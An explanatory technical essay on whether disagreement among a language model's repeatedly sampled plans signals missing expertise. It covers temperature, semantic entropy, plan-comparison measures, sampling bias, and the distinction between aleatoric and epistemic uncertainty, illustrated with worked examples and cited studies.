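# Does disagreement between a model's own sampled plans show that it lacks expertise?

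## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Generative models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question. Some researchers take contrary plans as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge the task requires. By the same reasoning, a model that proposes the same plan every time presumably has that knowledge.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 descriptions of symptoms that real people had posted online. They asked whether each person should go to an emergency room, see a doctor in the coming days, or stay at home and wait. Each model got each case ten times, in the same words and with no memory of earlier runs. One model, o4-mini-high, gave the right advice in all ten runs on 21 cases, in none on 4, and in only some on the other 20. The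 three options exclude each other, so its ten runs on each of those 20 cases included incompatible plans. By contrast, GPT-4.5-preview was right in either all ten runs or none on every case.

### Where the variety comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* traces the differences between identical runs to this draw. The probability of a whole text $y$, given a request $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

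$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

So for any task, the model assigns a probability, nearly always a tiny one, to every plan anyone could write. A sampled plan is one draw from that distribution.

Temperature controls how widely the draws scatter. It is a number $T$ by which the software divides the scores $z_i$ before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

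Suppose the next word can only be "doctor", "home" or "ambulance", with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.5 "doctor" rises to 87 percent, and at temperature 2 it falls to 51. The scores and whatever the model has learned are the same at all three temperatures.

At temperature 0 the software takes the top token each time, which is called greedy decoding, and this removes most of the variety. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models as agents, programs in which the model chooses actions such as searching for a document and reading it before it answers. On 20 questions with five runs each at temperature 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same series of actions every time, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different series per question. At temperature 0.7 Llama's average rose to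 3.3, but its accuracy stayed at 82 percent. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic is a known source of the remaining variety. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls it floating-point non-determinism. Users cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the settings that this model ignores.

The scores come from training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then adapt the model in post-training, for instance by training it on example answers or rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning). Post-training changes the probabilities, so a model's plans for the same task may be distributed quite differently before and after it. As Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, reasoning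 models such as o4-mini-high use additional computation when they answer. They typically write out intermediate steps first, and the software samples those steps too. Ten runs can therefore reach the same plan through ten different sets of intermediate steps. The plan's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets of steps that lead to it.

### What counts as a plan

A plan is a series of actions that should lead from a starting situation to a goal. It can have a single step, such as seeing a doctor. For agents that use software tools, Yagubyan (2026) writes the series as $(c_1, \dots, c_k)$ in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, where each action $c_i$ pairs a tool's name with the values the agent passes to it. For example, an action might pair "create a calendar event" with a date and a guest.

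*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) distinguishes two ways a plan can fail. Either some action cannot be executed at the point where it comes, or every action can be executed but part of the goal remains unmet. Several different plans can also succeed. *P3IV* (2022), a system that learns procedures from instructional videos, samples multiple valid plans for the same start and goal. Reordering steps is often enough to produce another valid plan.

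Disagreement here means how much plans sampled from one model for the same task differ in ways that matter, such as in actions or outcomes, and not in wording. Yagubyan found that fewer than 5 percent of agents' final messages matched exactly, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. One measure, semantic entropy, addresses this problem by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

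Disagreement between separate models (an ensemble) is different from disagreement within one model, and can occur without it. *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* tested three models on the treatment of unruptured aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery of the brain. Each model gave almost perfectly consistent answers when asked repeatedly, but in 7 of the 8 cases without a unanimous recommendation, Claude alone took the more conservative view.

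### What an expertise gap is

An expertise gap is a kind of task on which a model fails because it lacks knowledge or skill. Evidence of the failure has to come from outside the model's own samples, from an answer key, an expert, a simulator, or the result of carrying out the plan. If disagreement between samples itself counted as a gap, the claim that disagreement shows a gap would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

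In the medical study, two licensed physicians determined the correct answer for each case. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, use an answer key differently. They count a question as within a model's "knowledge boundary" if the model answers it correctly under greedy decoding, so the test depends on a single deterministic answer, not on the spread of samples. They call this a heuristic, because another decoding method might produce a better answer, and they restrict it to questions with clear-cut answers.

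Gaps in knowledge that experimenters create provide the clearest standard. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026), researchers wrote down an expert's knowledge of a task as formal rules, then damaged the rules to simulate students. Some students treat an object as the wrong type of thing, some ignore harmful side effects, and others cannot perform a key action and take detours around it. The researchers know which rule they broke, so they don't have to infer the gap from the students' plans.

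A single mistake is one of several things that can look like an expertise gap from outside. A model that gives the right advice in nine runs out of ten, and does as well on similar cases, has just made a mistake in the tenth, perhaps because it sampled an unlikely token early on. Whether it has a gap depends on its failure rate over many tasks of the same kind. The definition does not specify how high that rate must be, so whoever applies it has to choose a threshold in advance, and a model that is right half the time will be hard to classify under most thresholds.

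Unlucky outcomes are a separate case, since a patient can follow sound advice to wait at home and still get worse. If nobody could have foreseen this, more knowledge would not have helped. Researchers call such variation aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty that more knowledge would remove epistemic. A bad plan can also turn out well by luck.

A request can also be unclear, so that the model lacks the facts for a problem it could otherwise solve. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) separates missing facts from missing ability. It gave models planning problems either with every relevant fact or with some facts hidden, which the model had to obtain by asking. With all the facts, the models solved easy and medium problems almost perfectly. When they had to ask, even the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, returned an unworkable first plan on 58 percent of tasks. Knowing what to ask is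 also a skill, so it seems fair to call this an expertise gap, but the gap is in asking, and a remedy aimed at the model's knowledge of planning would not address it.

Sometimes there is no agreed standard for judging a model's plans. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether a patient with a recently treated bleeding ulcer should restart her blood thinner before going home. GPT-o1 advised against it in three runs and in favour in two. The researchers had picked cases on which guidelines give little direction and clinicians disagree. Neither plan can be marked as a failure, so the disagreement between runs is not, on its own, evidence that the model lacks expertise.

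### Two claims in one

"Disagreement shows a lack of expertise" runs together two statements:

- If a model's sampled plans disagree, the model has an expertise gap on that kind of task.
- If a model has an expertise gap on a kind of task, its sampled plans disagree.

Neither follows from the other. Someone who distrusts a plan because the samples scattered relies on the inference from disagreement to a gap. Someone who trusts a plan because all the samples matched needs gaps to produce disagreement, since otherwise the match could hide one. Four combinations are possible:

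| | Expertise gap | No expertise gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampled plans disagree** | Detected gap | False alarm |
| **Sampled plans agree** | Missed gap | Sound agreement |

Mehta's main experiment can fill the table's cells if we count a wrong majority answer as a gap, though this is a rough measure because one wrong answer does not establish a gap in a kind of task. He ran each of the four models ten times on 200 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. He classed a question as consistent if the ten runs contained at most two different series of actions, and as inconsistent if they contained four or more. Calculated from his percentages, Llama 3.1 70B's runs disagreed on 28 questions it got wrong and 76 it got right, and agreed on 11 it got wrong and 50 it got right. The remaining 35 questions had exactly three series and are not in the table.

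Llama gave wrong answers to 28 of the 104 questions with disagreement, or 27 percent. Those 28 made up 72 percent of the 39 questions it got wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two percentages are 34 and 35.

For disagreement to reliably imply a gap, $P(\text{gap} \mid \text{disagreement})$ must be close to one. At the very least, it must be well above the share of gaps among all tasks, or the user learns almost nothing from the disagreement. For gaps to reliably produce disagreement, $P(\text{disagreement} \mid \text{gap})$ must be close to one, which means few missed gaps. How close these probabilities must be to one depends on the consequences of errors. If a hospital sends every disagreement to a physician, false alarms take up working hours and missed gaps harm patients, so the hospital would presumably accept many false alarms to avoid a few missed gaps.

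Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities through the frequency of gaps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks have a gap, and the samples disagree on 90 percent of those tasks and 20 percent of the rest. That makes 90 detected gaps and 180 false alarms, so only a third of the disagreements point to a gap. If 500 of the tasks had a gap and the disagreement rates stayed the same, there would be 450 detected gaps and 100 false alarms, and 82 percent of the disagreements would point to a gap.

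### Three ways to score a signal

Most studies do not report these conditional probabilities directly. They usually measure disagreement on a scale and report one of three summary scores.

AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a random failure as more suspect than a random success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two failures have disagreement scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three successes have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, because it only compares failures with successes, and a signal with a fairly high AUROC can still produce many false alarms.

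Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items match. It ranges from −1, when one ordering is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. For example, if four tasks are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4 by disagreement and 1, 3, 2, 4 by error rate, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8. Yagubyan reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between the similarity of an agent's tool sequences and its correctness, which means the two are related, but only loosely.

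A signal is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. Rabanser and colleagues give the example that 80 percent confidence should correspond to 80 percent success. Here the agreement share, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, can serve as the confidence. If eight samples in ten agree on each of 50 tasks and the signal is calibrated, about 40 of the most common answers are right. A signal can rank tasks perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, if the agreement share is 0.95 on every success and 0.90 on every failure, the AUROC is 1, but the tasks at 0.90 all fail.

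## How disagreement between plans is measured

A measure of disagreement needs a rule for comparing two plans and a formula that combines the comparisons into one number. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that researchers have worked mostly on the formula, although the comparison rule limits a measure's performance more. Plans can be compared by wording, order of steps, actions, or predicted outcomes, and the same samples can disagree widely by one of these criteria but agree almost completely by another.

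### Ten plans for reheating soup

Suppose someone asks a model ten times how to reheat soup that is in a metal pot in the fridge, and no two replies have the same wording. In four of the plans, the cook pours the soup into a ceramic bowl, covers it, microwaves it for two minutes and stirs. Three plans are the same but leave out the cover. In another two, the cook microwaves the bowl for a minute, stirs, and microwaves it for another minute. In the last plan, the cook puts the metal pot in the microwave. The plans form ten groups when sorted by wording, four when sorted by action sequence, and two when sorted by the container in the microwave.

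The agreement share is the simplest summary of such groups. If $n_c$ of the $n$ plans are in group $c$, it is

$$a = \max_c \frac{n_c}{n}$$

The mean pairwise distance averages a distance $d$ over all pairs of plans:

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $d$ can be 0 for two plans in the same group and 1 for any other pair. It can also take values in between, so that plans with most of their steps in common count as close. Entropy uses the share $p(c) = n_c/n$ of every group:

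$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is in nats. It is 0 if all the plans are in one group and $\log n$ if each of the $n$ plans is in its own group. $e^H$ is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy, so 1.28 nats corresponds to about 3.6 groups.

| What is compared | Group sizes | Agreement share | Mean pairwise distance (0 or 1 per pair) | Entropy in nats |
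|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | ten of 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Action sequence | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Container in the microwave | 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The agreement share does not depend on how the plans outside the largest group are distributed. If one group had four plans and the other six plans were all different, the share would still be 0.4, but the entropy would rise from 1.28 to 1.75 nats.

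The choice of container affects safety here, because metal in a microwave can spark and start a fire, while a cover or an extra stir is harmless. The ten plans also agree more on the container than on anything else. Someone who rejects any task above 0.5 nats would reject this one when comparing action sequences, because of their harmless variety, but accept it when comparing containers, even though one plan in ten is dangerous. Nine metal pots and one ceramic bowl would also give 0.33 nats, since entropy does not depend on which group is larger. Counting the plans that contain a known hazard is therefore better than measuring how much the plans vary.

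The choice of comparison matters in real agents too. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times per task on text-based household chores, app use and online shopping. They scored the same runs with several measures and tested how well each one distinguished tasks where at least half the runs succeeded from tasks where fewer did. For GPT-5.4-mini on the app tasks, the number of distinct action sequences had an AUROC of 0.476, slightly worse than chance, while a graded similarity between sequences of tool names reached 0.847. On the shopping tasks, the number of distinct sequences did better, with 0.702 against 0.519 for graded similarity.

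Exact matching treats two runs as different even if the only difference is one extra action. Comparing only tool names can make even failed runs look alike in the shopping tasks, because nearly every run consists of searching, clicking a product, selecting options and buying. In the household tasks, 41 to 60 percent of the steps were "go to", and these differed only in their argument, the destination. Comparing only action names would treat them all as the same step, and would also treat "microwave the bowl" and "microwave the pot" as the same.

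### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, later revised the calculation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at temperature 1, and a separate one at temperature 0.1 that serves as the answer to be judged.
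2. Group the answers by mutual entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A language model checks pairs of answers in both directions, and two answers share a group only if each entails the other.
3. Add up the weights in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. An answer's weight is the probability that the model assigns to its text. If the provider hides these probabilities, each sample can count equally.
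4. Compute the entropy of the group totals.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. The answers are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, they have an entropy of 0.94 nats. Grouping the two answers that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

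The model that checks entailment needs the question as well as the answer, because "Paris" alone isn't true or false. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7 percent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 percent on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several grouping methods with a human's grouping. The methods included a general language model, a specialised entailment model and a method based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and none of these three was best on every score.

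Weighting answers by their probability favours short ones, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in some experiments.

Published values of "semantic entropy" can also refer to different quantities. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that the 2023 estimator averages $-\log p(c)$ over the groups with equal weight, which would be correct only if the groups were drawn at random according to their probabilities. For the Paris example, that average is 1.20 nats. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability and gives 0.33 nats.

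### Why entailment strains on long plans

Mutual entailment suits answers that state a single fact. Plans consist mostly of instructions such as "stir the soup", which are neither true nor false, so someone has to restate them as claims about what the plan contains before testing for entailment. Optional steps then separate plans that belong in the same group. For example, "the cook microwaves a covered bowl of soup" entails "the cook microwaves a bowl of soup", but the second claim does not entail the first.

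The same problem affects short answers that differ in detail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked about the launch of a television service, some answers gave the year and others the exact date. Their method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely fabrication. Hoche and colleagues measured the effect on pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders, which compare embeddings, overstate similarity instead. They gave 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. Such an encoder would presumably rate two plans as very similar even if one used the word "bowl" and the other "pot".

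Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and it improved detection in 120 of 126 settings. They assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable for a question like "What is the capital of France?", but correct plans for the same task can differ, so the training method would need changes before it suited plans.

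Longer plans are less likely to match in full. If two plans have ten steps each and every step matches with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole plans match only 35 percent of the time. Samples can also differ in order. When Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating sentences in biographies, they noted that one sample might describe a person's family where another described their profession, so the samples differed only in the order of the facts. They instead broke each biography into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy on new answers to those questions. For the soup, such a question could be "Which container goes in the microwave?"

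*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares two responses by dividing the number of claims they share by the number of claims that appear in either. This ratio doesn't depend on the order of the claims, which can matter in a plan. A plan to heat soup and then pour it into a bowl would count as identical to a plan to pour it first and then heat it, although the first plan heats a metal pot.

Planning researchers have developed comparisons that treat order more carefully. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) describes three, which compare plans by the actions they share, the states those actions produce, and their causal links. A causal link connects an action to a later action that needs its effect. For example, pouring soup into a bowl makes it possible to microwave the bowl of soup. Researchers can also convert a plan into a partial-order plan,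 which keeps only the ordering that the steps depend on, so differences in the order of independent steps disappear.

These comparisons can give very different results for the same pair of plans. In an example from *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), two plans for the same problem have no actions in common, so their action distance is 1, the maximum. Their state distance is 0.72 under one formula and 0.5 under another. Comparing states step by step penalises extra steps. The formula in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), for example, assigns the maximum difference to each state past the end of the shorter plan.

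Comparing only the end states avoids that penalty. In *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024), each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A program can apply each action's effects in order, starting from the initial situation, and record the final state. Nine of the soup plans end with hot soup in a ceramic bowl, so they form one group if the comparison leaves out details such as a cover. A simulator can do the same for effects that are hard to write as rules, such as how heat spreads. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) similarly groups sampled computer programs by what they do, then computes the entropy over the groups. To group them, it uses symbolic execution, which traces a program with symbols in place of specific inputs.

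A plan validator checks the preconditions of every step and whether the plan reaches the goal. If its rules are complete, it can identify bad plans without measuring disagreement. Disagreement is most useful where the rules are incomplete, but predicted end states are also least reliable there. A simulator that does not model metal in microwaves would put all ten soup plans in one group, and so would a language model that predicts outcomes and has the same gap.

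Ma and colleagues compare actions only where runs have reached the same state. In one household task, an agent had to put a salt shaker on a cabinet, and all ten runs succeeded. Five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs, or 44 percent, agreed at the starting state. All ten later reached a second countertop and took identical actions from there. The disagreement was confined to the harmless search at the beginning, which a single score for the whole task would not show. Averaged over all three models and sets of tasks, the AUROC of their measure was 0.811, against 0.632 for counting distinct sequences.

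### Settings that change the number

Disagreement generally rises with temperature. In the earlier example of "doctor", "home" and "ambulance", the entropy is 0.44 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature on trivia questions, the answers became more varied and less accurate, and semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones best at temperature 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1 and Cherif at 0.7, so a threshold from one of these studies would not apply to another.

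A small sample can miss plans that the model sometimes proposes. If a model proposes the metal pot with probability 0.1, there is a 35 percent chance that ten samples never include it, in which case the entropy by container is 0. With thirty samples, the chance is 4 percent. A user needs 299 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a plan that the model proposes one time in a hundred.

The maximum entropy also rises with the number of samples, from 1.61 nats with five to 2.30 with ten. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides entropy by $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of samples, to make values comparable. This puts every value between 0 and 1, but it can make a model appear to disagree less when it is sampled more. If half the samples give one plan and half another, the entropy is 0.69 nats whatever the number of samples, but after the division it is 0.5 with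 four samples and 0.3 with ten.

Small samples make a model look more consistent than it is. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, analyses this for yes-or-no questions. If the model says yes to question $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its self-consistency error is the chance that a fresh answer differs from its own most probable answer:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \min\{p(x),\, 1 - p(x)\}$$

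The obvious estimate is the fraction of the $n$ answers that differ from the majority. When $p(x)$ is 0.5, the true error is 0.5, but the estimate averages 0.25 with two answers and 0.38 with ten, because whichever answer comes up more often counts as the majority. The agreement share is too high for the same reason. The mean pairwise distance does not have this bias if $d$ is 0 or 1. Ma and colleagues prove the equivalent result for actions from the same state, and the proof also applies to whole plans.

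Nowak then asks how to spend a fixed budget of $B$ calls when the aim is to estimate the average error over a kind of task. With $m$ prompts and $n$ calls per prompt, $B = mn$, and the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{8m} + \frac{1}{\pi n} + \frac{1}{2nm}$$

The first term is large when there are few prompts, since they may not represent the task, and the second is large when there are few calls per prompt, because of the bias. For a total of $B$ calls, the bound is smallest with $m = \sqrt{\pi B/8}$ prompts and $n = \sqrt{8B/\pi}$ calls per prompt, so both numbers grow with the square root of $B$. For 1,000 calls, that is about 20 prompts with 50 calls each, and the typical error is then at most about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 0.5.

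This derivation assumes that the calls are independent and uses the worst-case bias, which occurs when a model's plans are evenly split. The bias is small when the plans nearly always agree, so more prompts with fewer calls each would presumably be better in that case. How to divide the budget between prompts and calls doesn't matter when deciding whether to trust one particular plan, because the whole budget then goes to a single prompt.

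*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy to reduce the number of samples needed for a single prompt. The method starts with a probability distribution over how many meanings the answers might have and how common each might be, and updates it with every sample. The estimate is the average entropy under the updated distribution, so it allows for meanings that have not come up yet. The method also uses the probability the model assigns to each sampled text. If the model assigns 0.95 to the text "It's Paris", the meaning "Paris" has a probability of at least 0.95, and one sample is enough to show that the entropy is low. The method can stop early on easy prompts and take more samples on hard ones. It needed 59 percent of the samples that Farquhar and colleagues' method needed for the same detection quality.

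That saving was measured on question answering and elementary mathematics. A long plan has so many possible wordings that the probability of any one is close to zero, so the lower bound on its group's probability is almost uninformative. Ciosek and colleagues describe this bound as key to their results, so the saving would probably be smaller for long plans.

Rewording the prompt adds variety of a different kind. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish repeated sampling with a fixed input from sampling over inputs with similar meanings. Suppose a model always chooses the ceramic bowl when the prompt says "reheat" and always the metal pot when it says "warm up". Repeated sampling with either prompt finds no disagreement at all, but pooling equal numbers of plans from both gives 0.69 nats. In general, the entropy of the pooled plans is the average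 entropy within a wording plus the mutual information between wording and plan, which measures how much the wording affects the choice:

$$H(\text{plan}) = H(\text{plan} \mid \text{wording}) + I(\text{plan};\, \text{wording})$$

*PlanU* (2025), a method for planning with language models under uncertainty, includes a test in which the researchers shuffled the prompt's sentences but kept the task description intact. The models produced different outputs for the same state, although this only slightly affected how fast the method converged on a plan. Farquhar and colleagues vary only the random seed and suggest rephrasing the prompt as an extension. Anyone who rephrases a prompt has to check that it still describes the same task. Warming soup "quickly" may call for a different plan from warming it "evenly", and disagreement between those plans would come from the edit.

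## The argument from disagreement to missing knowledge

Three premises support the step from disagreement to an expertise gap, and the step from agreement to sound knowledge:

1. The spread of the samples mirrors the model's uncertainty about the task.
2. That uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, not from the existence of many good answers.
3. Missing knowledge produces spread.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a model whose sampled plans disagree is missing knowledge. Premise 3 implies that a model whose plans agree has the knowledge, since its plans would otherwise have disagreed. Even if all three premises hold, disagreement on a single task does not establish an expertise gap. Establishing one requires failures on many tasks of the same kind.

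### Why prediction should spread probability

In pre-training, a model's penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a confident wrong prediction costs far more than a hesitant one. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, show what this penalty rewards. If $q$ is the distribution of answers in the data and $p$ is the model's distribution, the average score is

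$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] - D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$ does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far $p$ is from $q$ and is zero only when they match. Training can therefore raise the score only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in the data.

Suppose 70 of 100 training texts answer a request with plan A and 30 with plan B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, while one that gives A a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39 nats. Samples from the model with the lower loss split about 70 to 30, so their disagreement reflects the disagreement in the training texts.

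The same penalty supports premise 3. A model may have learned that emergency entrances are on the north side of hospitals about as often as on the south, but have no information about one particular hospital. Over many such hospitals, giving each side a probability of 0.5 produces an average loss of 0.69 nats, while giving north 0.99 produces an average loss of 2.31. Without the missing fact, a spread-out prediction has the lowest average loss. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* that a model's output distribution tends to be more uniform when the model does not know the answer to a difficult question.

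Premise 1 still has weak points. For an ordinary language model, $q$ is the distribution of what people wrote, including bad plans, so the model's samples can reproduce a dispute between writers that experts settled long ago. Post-training can also move the model's probabilities away from $q$. Suppose developers reward the right plan with 1 and any other with 0, and A is right 70 percent of the time. A model that always proposes A gets an average reward of 0.7, while one that splits its proposals 70 to 30 gets 0.58. Such a reward favours agreement between samples without adding knowledge, and lowering the temperature has the same effect.

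### When only one answer is right

The best case for premise 2 is a question with a single right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that high entropy then always means missing knowledge. They write $p^*$ for the true distribution of answers, and split the model's total uncertainty, measured as cross-entropy, into two parts:

$$CE(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + D_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

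The entropy of the true answers, $H(p^*)$, is the aleatoric part, and the divergence between the true answers and the model's is the epistemic part.

One of their examples is "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" Only insulin is right, so $H(p^*)$ is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is $-\log p(\text{insulin})$. If a model gives just two answers and their entropy is 0.5 nats, one has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The probability of insulin is then at most 0.8, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.22 nats, and it is 1.61 nats if insulin is the rarer answer. The spread proves that the model's knowledge is incomplete, but a user who takes the most common answer may still get the right one.

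Tomov and colleagues observe that researchers have tested uncertainty measures almost exclusively on questions like this. They contrast such questions with "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", to which metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers. Most requests for plans also have several plausible answers.

### Two coins with the same spread

Premise 2 fails when a model's uncertainty is aleatoric. Whether anyone can detect this from samples depends on how the entropy divides. Let $\theta$ stand for the possible states of the world that a model still considers, each with some probability. The entropy of an answer $Y$ is then

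$$H(Y) = I(Y;\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(Y \mid \theta)]$$

The mutual information $I(Y;\theta)$ is the epistemic part of the entropy, which learning the true $\theta$ would remove on average. The expected conditional entropy is the aleatoric part, which would remain.

*The Neural Testbed* (2021) uses two coins to illustrate the problem, with a 50:50 prediction for a single flip of each. Suppose one model assigns all its probability to its coin being fair, while another splits its probability equally between its coin having two heads and having two tails.

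| | Knows the coin is fair | Cannot tell two heads from two tails |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one flip, in nats | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected conditional entropy (aleatoric) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Chance that ten flips of the coin all match | 0.2 percent | 100 percent |

If a user asks either model for one flip in each of ten separate conversations, about half the answers are heads. Each conversation starts afresh, so the model that can't tell whether the coin has two heads or two tails doesn't stick with one answer across them. The frequencies are the same for both models, however many single answers the user collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes epistemic uncertainty as "averaged out" once a prediction combines all the hypotheses.

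Predictions of several flips at once do differ. In *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), both agents give tails a probability of one third on a single flip. One treats the flips as independent, and the other believes the coin always lands on the same side. The first agent therefore gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

A model's sampled plans can disagree even when it has the knowledge it needs. Suppose a model must route an ambulance over one of two bridges. If it has the information that both are equally fast, it may choose each bridge in half of its sampled plans. It may do the same if it has the information that one bridge is closed, but not which one. The model lacks a fact it needs only in the second case, but its plans disagree to the same degree in both.

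Tomov and colleagues prove this limit for every measure that uses only the model's distribution over answers. When the model gives two plans a probability of 0.5 each, its epistemic uncertainty is 0 if the true probabilities are also 0.5 each, and 0.69 nats if only one plan is right. Entropy, the agreement share and any other function of the model's two probabilities have the same value in both cases.

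Their epistemic uncertainty compares the model with the truth, whereas mutual information compares the model's own hypotheses with each other. If a model assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that a two-headed coin is fair, its mutual information is 0, but its divergence from the truth is 0.69 nats. Zero mutual information means that all the hypotheses to which the model assigns any probability make the same prediction, but they may all be false.

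### What an ensemble adds

Samples from one model mix its hypotheses together, so researchers use an ensemble to separate them. They train several models, for instance on different selections of data, and treat each as one value of $\theta$. They average the models' predictions, compute the entropy of that average to get the total entropy, and subtract the average entropy of the individual models to get the mutual information. For the fair coin, every model predicts 50:50, so the mutual information is 0. For the coin of unknown type, half the models should predict heads and half tails, so the mutual information is the full 0.69 nats.

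Mixed cases fall in between. Suppose five models give the north bridge probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the entropies of the individual predictions average 0.40 nats. The epistemic part is the difference, 0.29 nats.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) uses an ensemble trained on simulated datasets to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in this way. Training several large language models is expensive, and someone who only has access to a commercial model cannot retrain it. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes a single network with an additional random input, the epistemic index. Uncertainty is epistemic if the network's predictions change with the index and aleatoric if they stay the same. Changing an ordinary random seed, by contrast, does not change the model's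 prediction.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also wrongly suggest missing knowledge. Tomov and colleagues consider an ensemble in which each model puts all its probability on a different answer, which maximizes mutual information. If all those answers are equally correct, the averaged prediction matches the true distribution exactly, and the epistemic uncertainty, as they define it, is 0. This could happen in an ensemble of planners if each had settled on a different good plan.

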